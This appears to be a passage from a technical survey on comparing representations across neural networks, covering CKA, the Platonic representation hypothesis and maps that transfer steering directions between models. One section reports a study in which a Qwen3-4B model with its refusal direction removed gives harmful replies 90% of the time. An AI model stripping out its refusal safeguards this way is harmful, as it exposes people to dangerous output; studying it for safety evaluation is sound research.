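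Two models whose predictions are only nearly equal can have activations that no linear map relates. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this by rearranging the tokens. Suppose a two-dimensional model has four tokens, whose unembedding rows have length 10 and point east, north, west and south. After each text, the activation has length 1 and points in the same direction as the correct token's row, which gives that token a probability of about 99.99%. A second model swaps the positions of the north and west tokens and of the matching activations. Its predictions are almost identical, with a KL divergence below 0.001. But the activations for the east and west tokens, which were opposite in the first model, are perpendicular in the second, and a linear map can't make opposite vectors perpendicular.

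Nielsen and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch in image classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same data performed about equally well but had quite different activations. In their synthetic experiments, wider networks had more similar representations. Language models may be less prone to this because they often spread their probability over several plausible tokens, which constrains more of how their activations are arranged.

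The original theorem also covers only the last layer. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, extend it to earlier layers, where the activations of two models with the same outputs match up to a rotation, reflection and shift, with an error of at most

ε = c √(2L + L²) Δ

Here c and Δ don't depend on the model, and 1 + L bounds how much the later layers stretch or shrink small distances. If those layers preserve distances exactly, both L and the error are zero. Nelson and colleagues note that L is hard to measure. It is probably large in language models, since later layers respond strongly to some directions and weakly to others, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

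### Practical obstacles

Principal angles are undefined between a subspace of a stream of width 2,048 and a subspace of one of width 4,096, because the two don't lie in the same space. Layers are also hard to match, since layer 16 can be halfway through one model and near the end of another. Murphy and Brostow compare layers at the same relative depth, which assumes that models with different numbers of layers go through the same stages at the same rate.

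Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, also differ. A word may be one token in one model and three in another, so the two models' activations don't match up position by position. Of the 40,000 most frequent English words, Murphy and Brostow found 13,369 that met their other criteria and were single tokens in all five model families they studied. Researchers can avoid matching positions by averaging the activations over a text or using only its last token. But this choice matters a great deal. Llorente-Saguer found that two ways of summarising a prompt's tokens gave very different directions for harmful requests, even within the same model.

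Differences in training data and prompt format also make subspaces hard to compare. A chat model is trained with markers around each message that a base model may not have been trained on, and Guda's dimension counts changed with the variety of the prompts. A useful check, before attributing a difference to the models, is to run the same method twice on one model with different prompts. If those two subspaces differ, a difference between two models' subspaces is weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

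### Fine-tuned copies of one model

Most of these obstacles disappear when two models are fine-tuned copies of the same base. They have the same width, depth and tokeniser, and start with the same coordinates. Rotating the stream doesn't change the loss, so gradient descent doesn't push the copies toward different rotations. Principal angles between the two copies' subspaces therefore have a clear meaning.

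Gain, Singh and Ekbal (*One Model to Translate Them All?*, 2026) fine-tuned eight copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 5 to 10 million sentence pairs each. Four copies translate from English into Hindi, Bengali, Tamil or Telugu, and four translate the other way. For each copy and layer, they averaged the activations over the tokens of the translation, centred them and ran an SVD. They then measured the median principal angle between the leading directions of two copies. Among the copies that translate from English, these directions diverged substantially in the upper layers.

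Most of the change in CKA occurs at the last layer, layer 36. For copies that write different languages, the average score on the translation was 0.69–0.89 at layer 35 but only 0.10–0.25 at layer 36. Their score on the English source text was still at least 0.95 at layer 36. For copies that all translate into English, the score on the translation at layer 36 was 0.78–0.89. This makes sense, because the last layer has to select a word in the target language.

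The copies still use much the same neurons. The cosine similarity between their neurons' activation rates was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers, although this measure has a high baseline because rates can't be negative. Gain and colleagues conclude that the copies differ in the directions they use rather than in which neurons they use.

Merging the copies' weights tests this, since merging only works if the same weights do compatible things in each copy. For translation into English, the best merged model had an average BLEU score (overlap with a reference translation) of 22.1, versus 32.6 for the separate copies. For translation out of English, the score fell from 18.2 to 3.6. Copies that share coordinates can be compared meaningfully, but they may no longer use the same directions.

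### Scores that need no shared coordinates

To compare separately trained models, researchers usually give both models the same n inputs and compare the relations between the inputs. Let the rows of X be one model's activations. The table K = XXᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of inputs, and has n rows and n columns whatever the model's width. Rotating the activations doesn't change K. Centring the activations first gives a table K̄ for each model, and linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables:

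CKA = ⟨K̄_A, K̄_B⟩ / (‖K̄_A‖ ‖K̄_B‖)

⟨·,·⟩ multiplies matching entries and adds up the results, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries.

Suppose model A places *cat*, *dog* and *car* at 1, 0 and −1 on a line, and model B places them the same distance from each other in three dimensions, at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The centred tables are

K̄_A = [1, 0, −1; 0, 0, 0; −1, 0, 1]

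K̄_B = ⅓ [2, −1, −1; −1, 2, −1; −1, −1, 2]

with semicolons between the rows. The sum of products is 2, and the two norms are 2 and √2, so the CKA is 0.71. A third model that places the words at equal intervals along any line in any number of dimensions has a CKA of 1 with model A.

A general linear map can change a CKA score. Stretching model B's triangle tenfold along one axis lowers its CKA with the original from 1 to 0.71, even though a linear map could undo the stretch. So a low score doesn't rule out a linear relation between two models.

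Shared-nearest-neighbour scores ignore distances and look only at which inputs are close together. If N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the k nearest neighbours of input i in the two models, the score is

(1/n) Σ |N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

If, for every input, two models have three of the ten nearest neighbours in common, the score is 0.3. Any change that keeps the order of the distances leaves the score the same.

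### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality. Their main evidence came from images with captions. Language models that are better at predicting text arrange the captions more like vision models arrange the images, even though neither kind of model needs to have seen the other's data.

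The agreement is above chance but still limited. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, report a ten-neighbour score of 0.154 between Qwen2.5-72B and the image model DINOv2 on 1,024 pairs. On average, the two models share about 1.5 of each item's ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give a score of 10/1,023, or about 0.01.

Balestriero and LeCun also prove a version of the hypothesis for JEPAs, networks that learn to give related inputs matching vectors while keeping the full set of vectors spread out. In their idealised setting, networks trained separately on images and text learn the same representation up to a rotation. The result requires that the related pairs connect the same states of the world in both media, that every observation fully determines its state, and that the best solution is unique up to rotation.

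On this account, next-token prediction is a poor way to produce agreement, because it relates a text's beginning to its continuation, and the two share the author's wording, which no image contains. Captions that two people write for the same image share only the scene. A 109-million-parameter text JEPA trained on such pairs scored 0.184, higher than any language model tested. This result supports the idea that models can converge, but suggests that the training pairs matter at least as much as scale.

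Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, objects to the uniqueness condition. If two related inputs always show the same state, a network only has to give both the same vector. Nothing determines which different states should have nearby vectors, so two perfect solutions can be unrelated. The theorem avoids this problem if some pairs connect different but related states, which its formal definition allows. But captions describe only part of an image, so the experiments don't meet the theorem's conditions either way, as Balestriero and LeCun partly acknowledge. Li accepts the experiments as evidence about which training pairs work better.

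*The Concept of Representation in ML* questions whether agreement shows shared representation at all.

This 2026 critique warns against mistaking a shared correlation for a shared representation. For example, two models that both group photos of cows by the grass in the background would get a high similarity score. It recommends also studying how models use their representations in tasks.

### How width and layer selection raise the scores

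In February 2026, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argued that much of the apparent global agreement comes from the way researchers compute the scores. One problem is width. When there are few inputs relative to the number of dimensions, CKA is well above zero even for unrelated activations. If the activations are random, with equal variance in all directions, the formula gives approximately

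d / (n + d)

With 1,024 inputs, the CKA baseline is 0.5 for models of width 1,024 and 0.8 for models of width 4,096. Real activations concentrate their variance in fewer directions, so their baseline is lower, but it can still rise with model size. The baseline of the neighbour score, k/(n − 1), doesn't depend on width. Comparing only small subspaces also keeps the CKA baseline low, since two unrelated eight-dimensional subspaces would have a CKA of about 0.01 on the same number of inputs.

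The other problem is layer selection, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Comparing a 32-layer model with a 24-layer model gives 768 chances for a high score, and deeper models give more.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both at once:

1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, using the same shuffle at every layer, and again keep the highest score.
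3. Repeat the shuffling a few hundred times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the results exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry. However, the global trend only weakened, since a correlation of 0.45 is still positive.

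### Which structure converges

CKA covers all pairs of inputs and depends on their distances, while the neighbour score covers only close pairs and ignores their exact distances. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues tried to separate these two differences with a global score that ignores exact distances. They used each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that connects all n inputs with the smallest total length, and measured the share of links that two models' trees have in common.

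After calibration, this score also rose with model size, and it had a rank correlation of 0.968 with the neighbour score across the 204 pairs. The researchers then gave each shared neighbour or link a weight that depends on how well its normalised distances D_A and D_B agree:

exp(−|log D_A − log D_B| / τ)

In this formula, τ is a tolerance, and smaller values are stricter. The table shows how much of each score remained.

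| Tolerance τ | Shared neighbours | Shared tree links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

The scores must fall as the tolerance shrinks, so the decline alone is weak evidence. If the mismatches between distances follow an exponential distribution, an average mismatch of about 16% would produce all three figures for neighbours. The increase with model size also flattened under stricter tolerances, which is stronger evidence. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on exact distances.

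The global half of that conclusion is doubtful. Shi, Han and colleagues (October 2026) pointed out in *From Plato to Aristotle* that a minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour. These made up about 88% of the links the models shared, so the tree score mostly measures the same thing as a neighbour score with k = 1. The models shared more of the other links than chance would produce, but no trend with model size has been established.

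Shi and colleagues also dispute the February result, because calibrating the highest score over all layers can itself remove a trend. Suppose a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.30, and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.45. The calibrated scores are 0.29 and 0.18, so the large model now scores lower. This can mislead if the high threshold comes from a different layer than the real match. Among the LLaMA-1 models, calibration changed the trend from 0.68 to −0.85. When they used a fixed layer, either halfway through the language model or at its end, the trend in calibrated CKA kept its sign. They consider global convergence an open question.

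Even the neighbour result depends on how many inputs the researchers use. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) compares images and captions in collections of up to 15 million. In larger collections, each model finds a better match for an input, but the two models often no longer choose the same one. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this drop in agreement to scale. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,024 inputs but less than a ten-thousandth of 1% of 15 million, so the test is far stricter. When they increased the number of neighbours, k, in proportion to the collection, the score stayed fairly stable in several of their tests. Both findings are consistent with the models agreeing on broad groupings but disagreeing on fine detail.

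Most of this debate is about agreement between vision models and language models, but the case for global agreement is stronger between two language models. Murphy and Brostow compared activations for 1,456 words across 207 pairs of language models from different families. They used a version of CKA corrected for the width baseline, and compared layers at the same relative depth instead of choosing the best pair. The average score in late layers was 0.76, or 0.88 after they clipped extreme activation values. Width and layer selection therefore can't explain this agreement. But we can't tell from a high CKA which direction in one model corresponds to a given direction in the other.

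## Maps that carry directions from one model to another

To find out which directions in two models correspond, researchers can give both models the same items, such as words or sentences, and fit a matrix that maps one model's residual stream vectors to the other's. They then test the matrix on new items, because a matrix can fit the original vectors closely even when they are paired at random. In a stream of width 4,096, for example, an unpenalised linear map can usually fit up to 4,096 randomly shuffled pairs exactly.

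### Rotations and ridge regression

Let row i of X be the vector for item i in model A, and row i of Y the vector for the same item in model B. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which maps activations for other languages onto those for English, first subtracts the mean from each table. It then looks for the rotation or reflection R that minimises ‖XR − Y‖². This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, and the SVD solves it exactly:

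XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, and so R = UVᵀ

A rotation doesn't change the length of any row, so minimising the error means maximising tr(RᵀXᵀY), the sum of the dot products between rotated vectors and their targets. Substituting the SVD XᵀY = UΣVᵀ turns this into Σ σ_i z_i, where z_i are the diagonal entries of VᵀRᵀU. That matrix is orthogonal, so none of its entries can exceed 1. The sum is largest when every z_i equals 1, which R = UVᵀ achieves.

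When we rotated the toy model by 90°, the unembedding rows for *yes* and *no* went from (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the original to (0, 1) and (−1, 0) in the copy. Without centring, XᵀY is [0, 1; −1, 0], which is already a rotation, so R is the same matrix. R maps the original's final vector (2, 1) to the copy's final vector (−1, 2), even though the fit used only the unembedding rows.

Ridge regression allows any linear map but penalises large entries:

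W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

This map can also stretch and shear the space. Murphy and Brostow point out that it approaches XᵀY/λ when the penalty λ is very large. The rotation also comes from XᵀY but replaces its singular values with ones, so the two maps still differ.

The Procrustes formula also works for models of different widths, as long as U and V keep only the columns with non-zero singular values. The map then rotates a subspace of A onto a subspace of B and sends everything perpendicular to A's subspace to zero. The matched subspace can't have more dimensions than the narrower stream, or more than the number of items minus one. A map from width 4,096 to width 1,024 therefore loses at least 3,072 dimensions.

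Steering directions and readouts need different maps when the maps are fitted by ridge regression. Suppose model B stores model A's first coordinate at twice the size. Pushing A along (1, 1) then corresponds to pushing B along (2, 1), but the readout (1, 1) becomes (½, 1), which is 37° from (2, 1). Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, therefore carried steering directions with the A-to-B map and probes with the transpose of the B-to-A map. If the map is a rotation, both methods give the same vector.

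The researchers fitted the maps on neutral text in three instruction-tuned models, and used labels to find directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probes. Steering directions kept a smaller share of their effect than probes did in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria the researchers had set in advance. Even so, it would be risky to assume that a direction that works as a probe in the second model will also steer it.

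### J-lens vectors in 23 language models

Murphy and Brostow asked whether models agree on how a push changes the output. They fitted the J-lens to 23 language models from five families, with 160 million to 32 billion parameters. In each model, they computed J-lens vectors for the 1,456 words they had used to compare activations, and the cosine between every pair of these vectors. They compared the resulting tables of cosines across the same 207 pairs of models from different families, using the same corrected CKA.

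| Vectors compared | Average CKA |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors at the first block | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors 87% of the way through | 0.78 |
| Unembedding rows alone | 0.64 |
| Late J-lens vectors, all blocks replaced by random ones | 0.57 |
| Late J-lens vectors, words shuffled | 0.002 |

Much of the agreement comes from the unembedding. Blocks add to the stream, so the unembedding rows pass almost unchanged through random blocks, and the ten models in that control still scored 0.57. The trained blocks add about 0.21. In another control, Murphy and Brostow removed from each model's table everything predictable from its unembedding table. The remainders still agreed across models, with CKA rising from 0.40 in early layers to 0.54 in late ones.

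They also compared how the words' J-lens scores vary together over real text. A readout keeps its value under any invertible change of coordinates, so this comparison doesn't depend on angles in the residual stream. It gave a CKA of 0.91 in late layers, compared with 0.54 for random blocks.

As in the comparison of activations, neither width nor layer selection can explain the agreement, so these results largely address the objections that Gröger and colleagues raised to earlier similarity scores. A score based on the ten nearest neighbours also rose with depth. The evidence for convergence with scale is weaker, because most of the increase in CKA occurred at sizes below about a billion parameters. Agreement between vision and language models is much lower, with a corrected CKA of 0.34 between image classifiers and language models on 161 class names.

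### Steering with another model's vector

For the steering test, Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the J-lens vectors of 6,000 words and applied it to those of 300 others, none of which shared a stem with the first group. They added each rotated vector to the second model's stream and recorded how the probabilities of 2,499 other words changed. A good vector for *dog* should raise the probability of *puppy* more than that of *carburetor*, and by about as much as the second model's own vector for *dog* does. The table gives the rank correlation between the changes from the rotated vectors and those from the second model's own vectors, averaged over 56 ordered pairs of models.

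| Map | Halfway through | Late layers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Rotation after evening out each model's variances | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Ridge regression | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Rotation fitted on shuffled words | about 0 | about 0 |

Murphy and Brostow report that the rotation recovers 92% of the best linear map's steering, but this is the ratio of the two correlations (0.72/0.78), not a share of the steering effect. In late layers, the two maps had equally strong effects on the steered word, slightly stronger than the effect of the second model's own vector. The steering vectors were about as long as a typical activation's distance from the mean, which is enough to make almost any steered word the top prediction, so the side effects are the more informative test.

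The second row of the table shows that most of the gap to ridge regression comes from differences in variance. The rotation preserves lengths, so it can't correct for an axis that varies more in one model than in the other.

The correlations also compare two vectors inside one model. When two models each used their own vector for the same word, the side effects correlated at only about 0.44. So the rotation finds roughly the right direction in the second model, but the two models respond differently to matching directions. Murphy and Brostow prove that an exact rotation exists only if those responses are the same, so the match between their models is approximate.

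Maps can also succeed without the J-lens. Rotations fitted on activations gave a correlation of 0.81 with the effects of the second model's own activation vectors.

### From words to images

Qwen3-VL-2B answers questions about images, which it divides into patches. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between a language model's vectors for *elephant* and *dog*, rotated it, and added it to the patches of a dog photo. The model's answer then named an elephant. They also put two photos of the same kind of object side by side and changed the patches in only one half. In 92% of these tests, the model's answer placed the new object in that half alone.

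On whole images, the rotation succeeded in 87% of tests and ridge regression in 84%, each at its best strength. At the best strength for ridge regression, the rotation succeeded in 72%. Rotated GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector based on which words occur together, succeeded in 51%, so general knowledge about word associations explains a good part of the result. In the image generator SDXL, the new object appeared in 55% of images with rotated vectors, 66% with ridge regression, and 89% with SDXL's own vectors.

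Both of those models learned from images paired with text. A harder test used 19 image classifiers trained only on numbered classes, without text. A rotation fitted on some class names raised the scores of other classes in all 437 pairs of classifier and language model, and it worked in both directions. Its effect was 84–85% as large as that of ridge regression, but only 20–23% as large as that of the receiving model's own vector. About two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so the map seems to carry the broad category better than the exact class.

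The J-lens vectors of DINOv2 and DINOv3, vision models that learn from unlabelled images, agreed with those of language models less well than when the vision models' blocks were randomised, although their activations did agree. Murphy and Brostow conclude that agreement between J-lens vectors requires training that runs all the way to a meaningful output, such as a word or class.

### Shared vocabulary and similar training text

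All 1,456 words in the comparison are single tokens in all five model families. This favours common words, which every model has seen many times in similar English text, so the models might agree only because they learned the same word associations. To test this, Murphy and Brostow removed from the J-lens tables everything that co-occurrence counts and GloVe vectors could predict. The late-layer CKA fell only from 0.78 to 0.72.

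This makes simple co-occurrence an unlikely explanation, but the control leaves in many other regularities of text, such as grammar and the order of events. The text-free image classifiers only partly avoid the problem, because ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a hierarchy of English words.

Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, studied nine small models with separate vocabularies, each trained on a single language. The training texts weren't translations of each other, and in samples of the non-English text, at most 0.1% of lines were English. When two models were given translations of the same sentences, their last layers had an average CKA of 0.78, compared with 0.17 for shuffled sentences. Five larger models from different research groups averaged 0.71, compared with 0.18 for shuffled sentences.

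Agreement therefore does not require a shared vocabulary, though it may require similar subject matter, since texts in different languages describe much the same world. Agreement was weaker between languages with less similar syntax.

### A large error and good retrieval

Zhou and colleagues fitted three kinds of map on about 4,000 translated sentences per language pair. They used the remaining sentences to measure how often a mapped sentence was closest to its own translation.

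| Map (last layer) | Correct translation found | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 88.7% | 0.689 |
| Linear map plus a constant | 81.4% | 0.439 |
| Small neural network | 80.9% | 0.456 |
| No map | 0.2% | 2.258 |

In the middle layers, the rotation found 92–99% of translations from English into French, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, but at layer 8 the error vector was still 79–93% as long as the target vector.

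The two results are compatible because retrieval only requires the correct sentence to be closer than the others. Suppose the targets for two sentences are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and the map produces (1, 0, 0.9) and (0, 1, 0.9). Each error is 0.9 times as long as its target, but it lies along the third axis, where the two targets don't differ. Each mapped vector has a cosine of 0.74 with the right target and 0 with the wrong one, so retrieval is perfect.

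The linear map has a smaller error because least squares shrinks its output along directions it predicts poorly. If two models' values along some direction have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, passing the value on unchanged gives a mean squared error equal to the variance, while halving it first gives three quarters of that. But shrinking some directions more than others changes the angles between sentence vectors, which Zhou and colleagues suspect is why the linear map retrieves fewer translations.

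They also found that 88–93% of the rotation's squared error was outside the target's ten strongest directions, and 68–73% was outside its 50 strongest. They conclude that the rotation matches the directions that the target uses and errs in those it barely uses, which is true of the total error. But an error spread evenly over all 768 dimensions would put 99% outside any ten directions and 93% outside any 50, so the error per direction is larger than average in the target's strong directions. It probably does little harm there because the target's variance is larger still.

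Zhou and colleagues suggest that the remaining error may not matter, because it lies in directions the model might not use. But a direction's low variance is poor evidence that the model doesn't use it. In Salfati's experiment on GPT-2, discarding the last 0.1% of the variance tripled the perplexity.

Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly by intervening on the German model as it completed a sentence about a country's capital. They replaced its activation for that country with the English model's activation for a different country, after rotating it. The probability of the second country's capital rose in 85% of cases, compared with 98% when the replacement came from the German model itself and about 50% for random vectors. Across five target languages, the rate for rotated activations was 66–85%. These results are for the best starting layer. With a fixed starting layer, the German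 figure was 80%.

The paper describes this as flipping the prediction, but a capital's probability can rise without that capital becoming the model's answer. Zhou and colleagues excluded the linear map from this test partly because it often raised the original capital's probability even more. The success rates they report for the rotation don't take the original capital's probability into account.

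### Carrying a whole subspace

These experiments moved single directions or entire activations. To carry a k-dimensional subspace with orthonormal basis E from one model to another, one would map each column, which gives RᵀE. A first check is how much of the subspace survives:

‖RᵀE‖² / k

This is 1 if the whole subspace lies in the part of the stream that the map matches. It averages at most a quarter for a random subspace and a map from width 4,096 to width 1,024. If the map preserves the subspace, one can measure the principal angles between RᵀE and the subspace that the same method finds in the second model, and compare them with the angles from a map fitted on shuffled items. Intervening on RᵀE in the second model would then show whether it has the same function there.

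Near-perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee success in this test, because both kinds of map mainly fit the directions along which the items vary most. Huang and Hahn found that a subspace in GPT-2 can matter a great deal even when it doesn't contain the directions of greatest variation.

One result suggests that a map fitted on words can carry other content. Murphy and Brostow fitted a rotation on the activations for 6,000 isolated words in four instruction-tuned models, then used it to transfer directions for seven character traits from one model to another. On average, the transferred directions had 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own directions, with a wide 95% interval of 38% to 78%.

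### Comparing models through shared words

If each model's activations can be turned into words, researchers can compare the words and don't need a map. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Alarm*, used the J-lens in this way to compare how well models distinguish dangerous requests from harmless ones:

1. Give each model 313 forbidden requests and 320 harmless ones that sound alarming.
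2. Just before the reply begins, record the 100 highest-ranked J-lens tokens at every layer.
3. Count how many of them are on a fixed list of safety words in several languages, such as *illegal*, *dangerous* and *cannot*, and add up the counts over all layers.
4. Compute the AUROC for separating forbidden from harmless requests by this count.

The score depends only on the order of the counts within a model, so it can compare models with different widths, depths and tokenisers. For the table, a separate grading model classified the replies to the forbidden requests as harmful or not.

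| Model | AUROC | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 | 7% |
| Qwen3-4B with extra safety training | 0.976 | 35% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 | 2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 | 5% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 | 20% |
| Qwen3-4B with its refusal direction removed | 0.593 | 90% |

The model with extra safety training shows that a high AUROC doesn't guarantee safe replies, although grading errors may explain part of this result. The model learned to offer a safe alternative instead of refusing, and Prosvirnin and colleagues think the grader misclassified some of these longer answers as harmful.

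They interpret the lowest score as a failure to recognise danger. However, the safety list includes words for refusing, such as *cannot* and *apologize*. Removing a model's refusal direction would lower its count of these words even if the model still represented the request as dangerous. Llorente-Saguer's probes could still detect harmful prompts after that direction was removed, which supports this simpler explanation.

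The protocol needs no grader to compute its score, but people chose the word list and sorted the requests into forbidden and harmless. It also reduces each model to one AUROC per list, so two models can have the same score while using subspaces of different sizes. The protocol would miss any part of a subspace that doesn't bring a listed word into the top 100.

### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

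Researchers can't fit a map to a closed model because they can't see its activations, but some companies provide the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference between two of these, such as those for *yes* and *no*. This difference is a linear readout because, as in the proof by Roeder and colleagues, it equals (u_yes − u_no) · z, where z is the final vector after normalisation.

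In each model, the readout direction v is u_yes − u_no. If a linear map A carries the open model's z to the closed model's and also matches up the two readout directions, so that Aᵀv_closed = c·v_open, then the two models' log-odds must be proportional. No map of this kind can be accurate if the log-odds correlate poorly. A good correlation supports a match along this one direction but doesn't test the rest of the final space.

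Chlenski and colleagues compared eleven models on yes-or-no questions about short passages. They measured agreement between models by r², the share of the variation in one model's values that a straight line predicts from the other's. The models' log-odds of answering yes had a median r² of 0.72. They then removed one sentence at a time and compared the changes in log-odds, which show how much each sentence influenced the answer. The median r² for these changes was 0.45, and it was 0.17 when they removed single words instead.

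Part of the difference arises because the log-odds fall into two clusters, one for each correct answer. Among questions with the same correct answer, the r² for the log-odds was only 0.41–0.50, close to the 0.43 for the effects of removing sentences. Much of the apparent agreement between models is therefore agreement about which answer is right.

In the open models, Chlenski and colleagues could also measure how removing a sentence changed z. The length of the change correlated strongly across models (r² = 0.84), but its alignment with the readout correlated much less (0.20). Attention patterns were even more alike (0.90), but one model's patterns predicted almost nothing about which sentences influenced another model's answer. Similar attention patterns are therefore weak evidence that the same sentences determine two models' answers.

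An open model can still be a useful stand-in for some prompts. On the third of prompts where one passage sentence strongly supported Qwen2.5-14B's answer, Qwen identified the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o 82% of the time, compared with 63% for picking the sentence by word overlap. On the rest, Qwen's success rate was 47%. The comparison excludes the Claude and GPT-5 models because they provided no log-probabilities.
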